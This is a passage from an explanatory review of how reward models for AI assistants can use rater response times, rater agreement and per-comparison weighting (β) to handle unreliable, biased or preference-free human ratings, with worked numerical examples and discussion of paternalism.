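The method also assumes that all raters have the same boundary, so a rater who settles for less evidence will seem to have stronger preferences. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for different boundaries and agree that people's caution may vary in practice. As with the snacks, a higher drift may come from better information, such as knowing the subject, rather than a stronger preference.

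In simulations, the method approached the true average as the data grew, while the usual model stopped improving. Echenique and colleagues also tested both on real choices, reusing the data in which 98 people made 13,793 choices between ten dollars later and less money now. They compared the direction of each method's estimate with that of the average of 98 separate estimates, one per person. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the new method reached about 0.998 and the usual model levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement is small, and the test used choices about money, not ratings of AI answers. Echenique and colleagues say that the standard datasets for training AI assistants do not yet record response times.

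An assistant could also adapt to one person instead of learning an average. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) study a model that predicts a new person's next choice from a few of her comparisons, without further training. They prove that the model can fail for some people even with unlimited comparisons, and argue that using response times solves the problem.

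This happens because choices level off as preferences get stronger. In a simple case with one feature, the model's input is tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 when the preference θ is 1 and 0.96 when it is 4. The model can only multiply this input by a constant. If the constant gives the right estimate for a person whose preference is 1, it gives about 2.1 for a person whose preference is 4. The ratio of choice to time does not level off.

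Sun and colleagues prove only that a simplified, single-layer network cannot adapt from choices alone, although they describe such adaptation as fundamentally impossible. Under the same assumptions, ordinary logistic regression could learn the new person's preferences from enough of her choices.

### Response times in a real set of ratings

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested response times on MultiPref, a collection of ratings of AI answers by 227 people. The method uses only the order of each rater's own times, so a naturally slow reader doesn't appear to have weak preferences. For MultiPref, it also grouped comparisons by text length.

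Suppose a rater makes one choice quickly and another slowly. Write *s*₁ and *s*₂ for how much higher the reward model scores the answer she picked in the quick and the slow comparison. Training makes the following probability as large as possible:

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

If the differences are 1.7 for the quick choice and 0.5 for the slow one, the probability is 42%. If they are swapped, it is 17%. Training therefore pushes the reward model towards larger differences for quicker choices. For a single comparison, the formula reduces to the usual one.

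In simulations where response speed did reflect preference strength, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as the usual model to predict choices or measure preference strength equally well. On MultiPref, response times did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues then replaced response times with other signs of preference strength and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. When they used agreement among the four people who rated each pair, the score was 3.0 percentage points higher than with the usual model. When they used the raters' own statements that a preference was slight or clear, the score was only 0.6 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

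Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the times were misleading because, for each pair, raters also had to state how strong their preference was, judge the answers in several categories and justify their choices. A rater with a strong preference might decide at once and then spend several minutes explaining why. Practice could also have distorted the ranking by making raters faster, so that their later preferences looked stronger than their earlier ones.

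The result shows that the total time on a rating page can be a poor measure of preference. Response times may still be useful for AI answers, because researchers could record the moment of choice before asking for anything else. Krajbich and colleagues' warning about fast choices also applies, since a rater may choose quickly because one answer is obviously bad, and that is weak evidence of how good the other one is.

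Agreement among raters measures the strength of a preference more directly than timing does. If four out of four raters pick the same answer, the difference between the answers is probably larger than if three out of four do, for the same reason that error rates indicate preference strength in the Boltzmann model. But measuring agreement takes more work than timing, because several people have to rate each pair. Raters can also agree because they share a mistake, such as a preference for long answers.

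### A different beta for each comparison

Another approach is to give unreliable comparisons a lower β. To see what this can achieve, suppose several raters compare the same two answers. Let *z*ᵢ be 1 if rater *i* picks A and −1 if she picks B, and let *d* be the reward of A minus the reward of B. The reward model chooses the *d* that maximises

$$L(d) = -\sum_i \ln\big(1+e^{-\beta_i z_i d}\big), \qquad\text{and}\qquad L'(0)=\tfrac12\sum_i \beta_i z_i$$

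The curve bends downwards everywhere, so if it is rising at zero, its peak is above zero. A therefore gets the higher reward exactly when the sum of the β*ᵢz*ᵢ is positive. In effect, the raters vote, with each vote weighted by that rater's β. When all raters have the same β, the majority wins, whatever the value of β.

Singhal and colleagues base β on how difficult a comparison seems, judged by signs such as the rater's clicks and the time she spends. This can help if some comparisons are much more reliable than others. Suppose 300 hurried raters prefer a long, wrong answer to a short, correct one by 225 to 75, and 100 careful raters prefer the correct one by 80 to 20. If all votes count equally, the wrong answer wins by 245 to 155. If each vote is weighted by β, and β is 0.2 for the hurried raters and 1 for the careful ones, the correct answer wins by 95 to 65.

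However, time alone is an ambiguous sign of reliability. A rater who takes five minutes may have been undecided, or she may have set a higher boundary and been checking the facts, and only the higher boundary raises β.

Horter and colleagues argue that β should also depend on which answer the rater chose. Many people read a description of Linda, a former activist, and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A method that lowers β for every rating of this question also discounts the people who got it right. Instead, Horter and colleagues ask a language model to estimate the probability *D* that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

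$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-k(\theta-D)\big)}$$

θ is the value of *D* at which β falls to a half, and *k* sets how sharply β falls. With θ at 0.5 and *k* at 10, a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% probability gets 0.05. If three raters choose the biased answer and one chooses the correct answer, the correct answer wins by 0.95 to 0.15.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions covering 29 kinds of bias. They trained a small language model with each version of the reward model and measured how often it answered correctly. Before this training, it was correct 42.4% of the time.

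| Ratings that favour the biased answer | Correct answers, same β | Correct answers, varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed β, the language model was right only about 2% of the time, even though a quarter of the ratings were correct. The biased answer wins the vote in nearly every comparison, so the reward model scores it higher and the language model learns to give it almost every time. Horter and colleagues tried fixed values of β from 0.1 to 1 and found no real difference, as expected if a global β only rescales the rewards. Assigning β at random didn't help either.

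Horter and colleagues constructed these ratings instead of collecting them from hurried people. They took questions with known answers, paired each correct answer with a biased one, and marked the biased one as preferred three times out of four. The experiment shows that the method can resist a strong bias of a known kind, but it does not measure how often real raters are biased or whether haste makes them more so.

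The result depends heavily on how well the language model that judges the ratings recognises each bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that it recognised more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, the rise was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge's systematic errors, and more labelled data to choose θ and *k*.

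In this test, the judge supplied the information about which answer was right, because most of the ratings favored the wrong one. Developers with a judge this accurate might do better to use its verdicts directly and ignore the raters. The method would be more useful where raters have information that the judge lacks, but the experiment did not test that.

Treating this β as part of an observation model also causes a problem. Suppose the correct answer has a reward 2 higher than the biased one. With the values of β above, the formula gives an 87% probability that a rater picks the correct answer and a 47.5% probability that she picks the biased one. These add up to more than 100% because β depends on which answer she picks, and she has not yet picked one. The method therefore weights votes and does not describe how people choose. A model of the bias would include a separate pull towards the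 biased answer, like the pull towards the default in the puzzle study.

### Ratings that may express no preference

Every method so far assumes that the rater has a preference for the observer to find. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have none. Since the 1960s, survey researchers have found that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, and that their answers may change at random if asked again. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same pattern in PRISM, where people score AI answers, and PluriHarms, where they score how harmful a request is.

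Two scores by the same person for similar material counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100. This happened in 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 for harmfulness, and a reworded version of much the same request at 0.

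In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and the answer were identical both times. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of these involved material, such as a greeting, on which nobody would have a real preference. In another 14, they thought the rater had formed an opinion on the spot, for example about whether a neutral answer on a celebrity was balanced or evasive. These proportions apply only to inconsistent cases, and they depend on the researchers' view of what people could have opinions about.

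The Boltzmann model cannot distinguish a rater who has no preference from one who has a preference but chooses at random, because both split their choices evenly. Developers might want to give the rater with a preference more time, but more time would not help the one without.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent ratings did not mostly cancel out, as pure noise would. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

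This finding shows that the choice of raters matters, but it does not show that the remaining raters are right. Removing the same number of raters at random would also flip some close verdicts. The scale may also contribute to the pattern, because someone who gives 100 to every dangerous request is perfectly consistent, while someone who thinks most requests are borderline and scores them around 50 has room to vary in both directions. Removing inconsistent raters could then remove people with moderate views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether their filter would improve a reward model.

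They also consider the simpler explanation that the raters were not paying attention, but reply that raters who passed attention checks were still inconsistent, and that the inconsistency depended on the material's wording and content. They mention time pressure as a cause of snap judgements, but their results do not separate its effect from those of other causes.

Averaging many ratings can also fail to remove errors when the raters work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress or distressing material may change what raters reward. Suppose raters choose the more comforting of two answers 45% of the time normally, but 80% of the time under strain. If 30% of the ratings come from strained people, raters choose the comforting answer about 56% of the time overall, and hiring more raters under the same conditions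 will not change that. A tight deadline for all raters could have a similar effect. The paper's claim is so far a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and most of the public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, not from those who compare AI answers.

### Overruling the rater

Developers who lower β for some choices or remove some raters are deciding that some raters' choices do not reflect what those raters wanted. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that this risks paternalism, especially when a language model makes the decision. They reply that they override choices only where psychologists have long found that people choose less rationally. They also point out that the assistant will pass any biases it learns on to its users.

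Their reply works well for the question about Linda. Most people who see why their answer is impossible would probably want to change it, and an assistant that repeats the mistake doesn't help them. The reply works less well when there is no correct answer. Horter and colleagues mention the extra weight people give to losses as a possible source of bias. A rater who prefers cautious financial advice may be making a mistake, or she may really mind losing money more than she enjoys gaining it. If the judge lowers her β, it replaces her weighting of losses with its own.

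Using the same β for everyone still assumes that all ratings are equally reliable, which is probably false, and it lets a hurried majority outvote a careful minority. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot establish which choices are mistakes, so developers have to make some assumption about this either way.

Before lowering β for a type of choice, developers could at least return a sample of those comparisons to the raters who made them, explain the suspected mistake and let them choose again without a time limit. If most raters change their minds, the correction has their support. If they repeat their choice, developers have good reason to count it in full.
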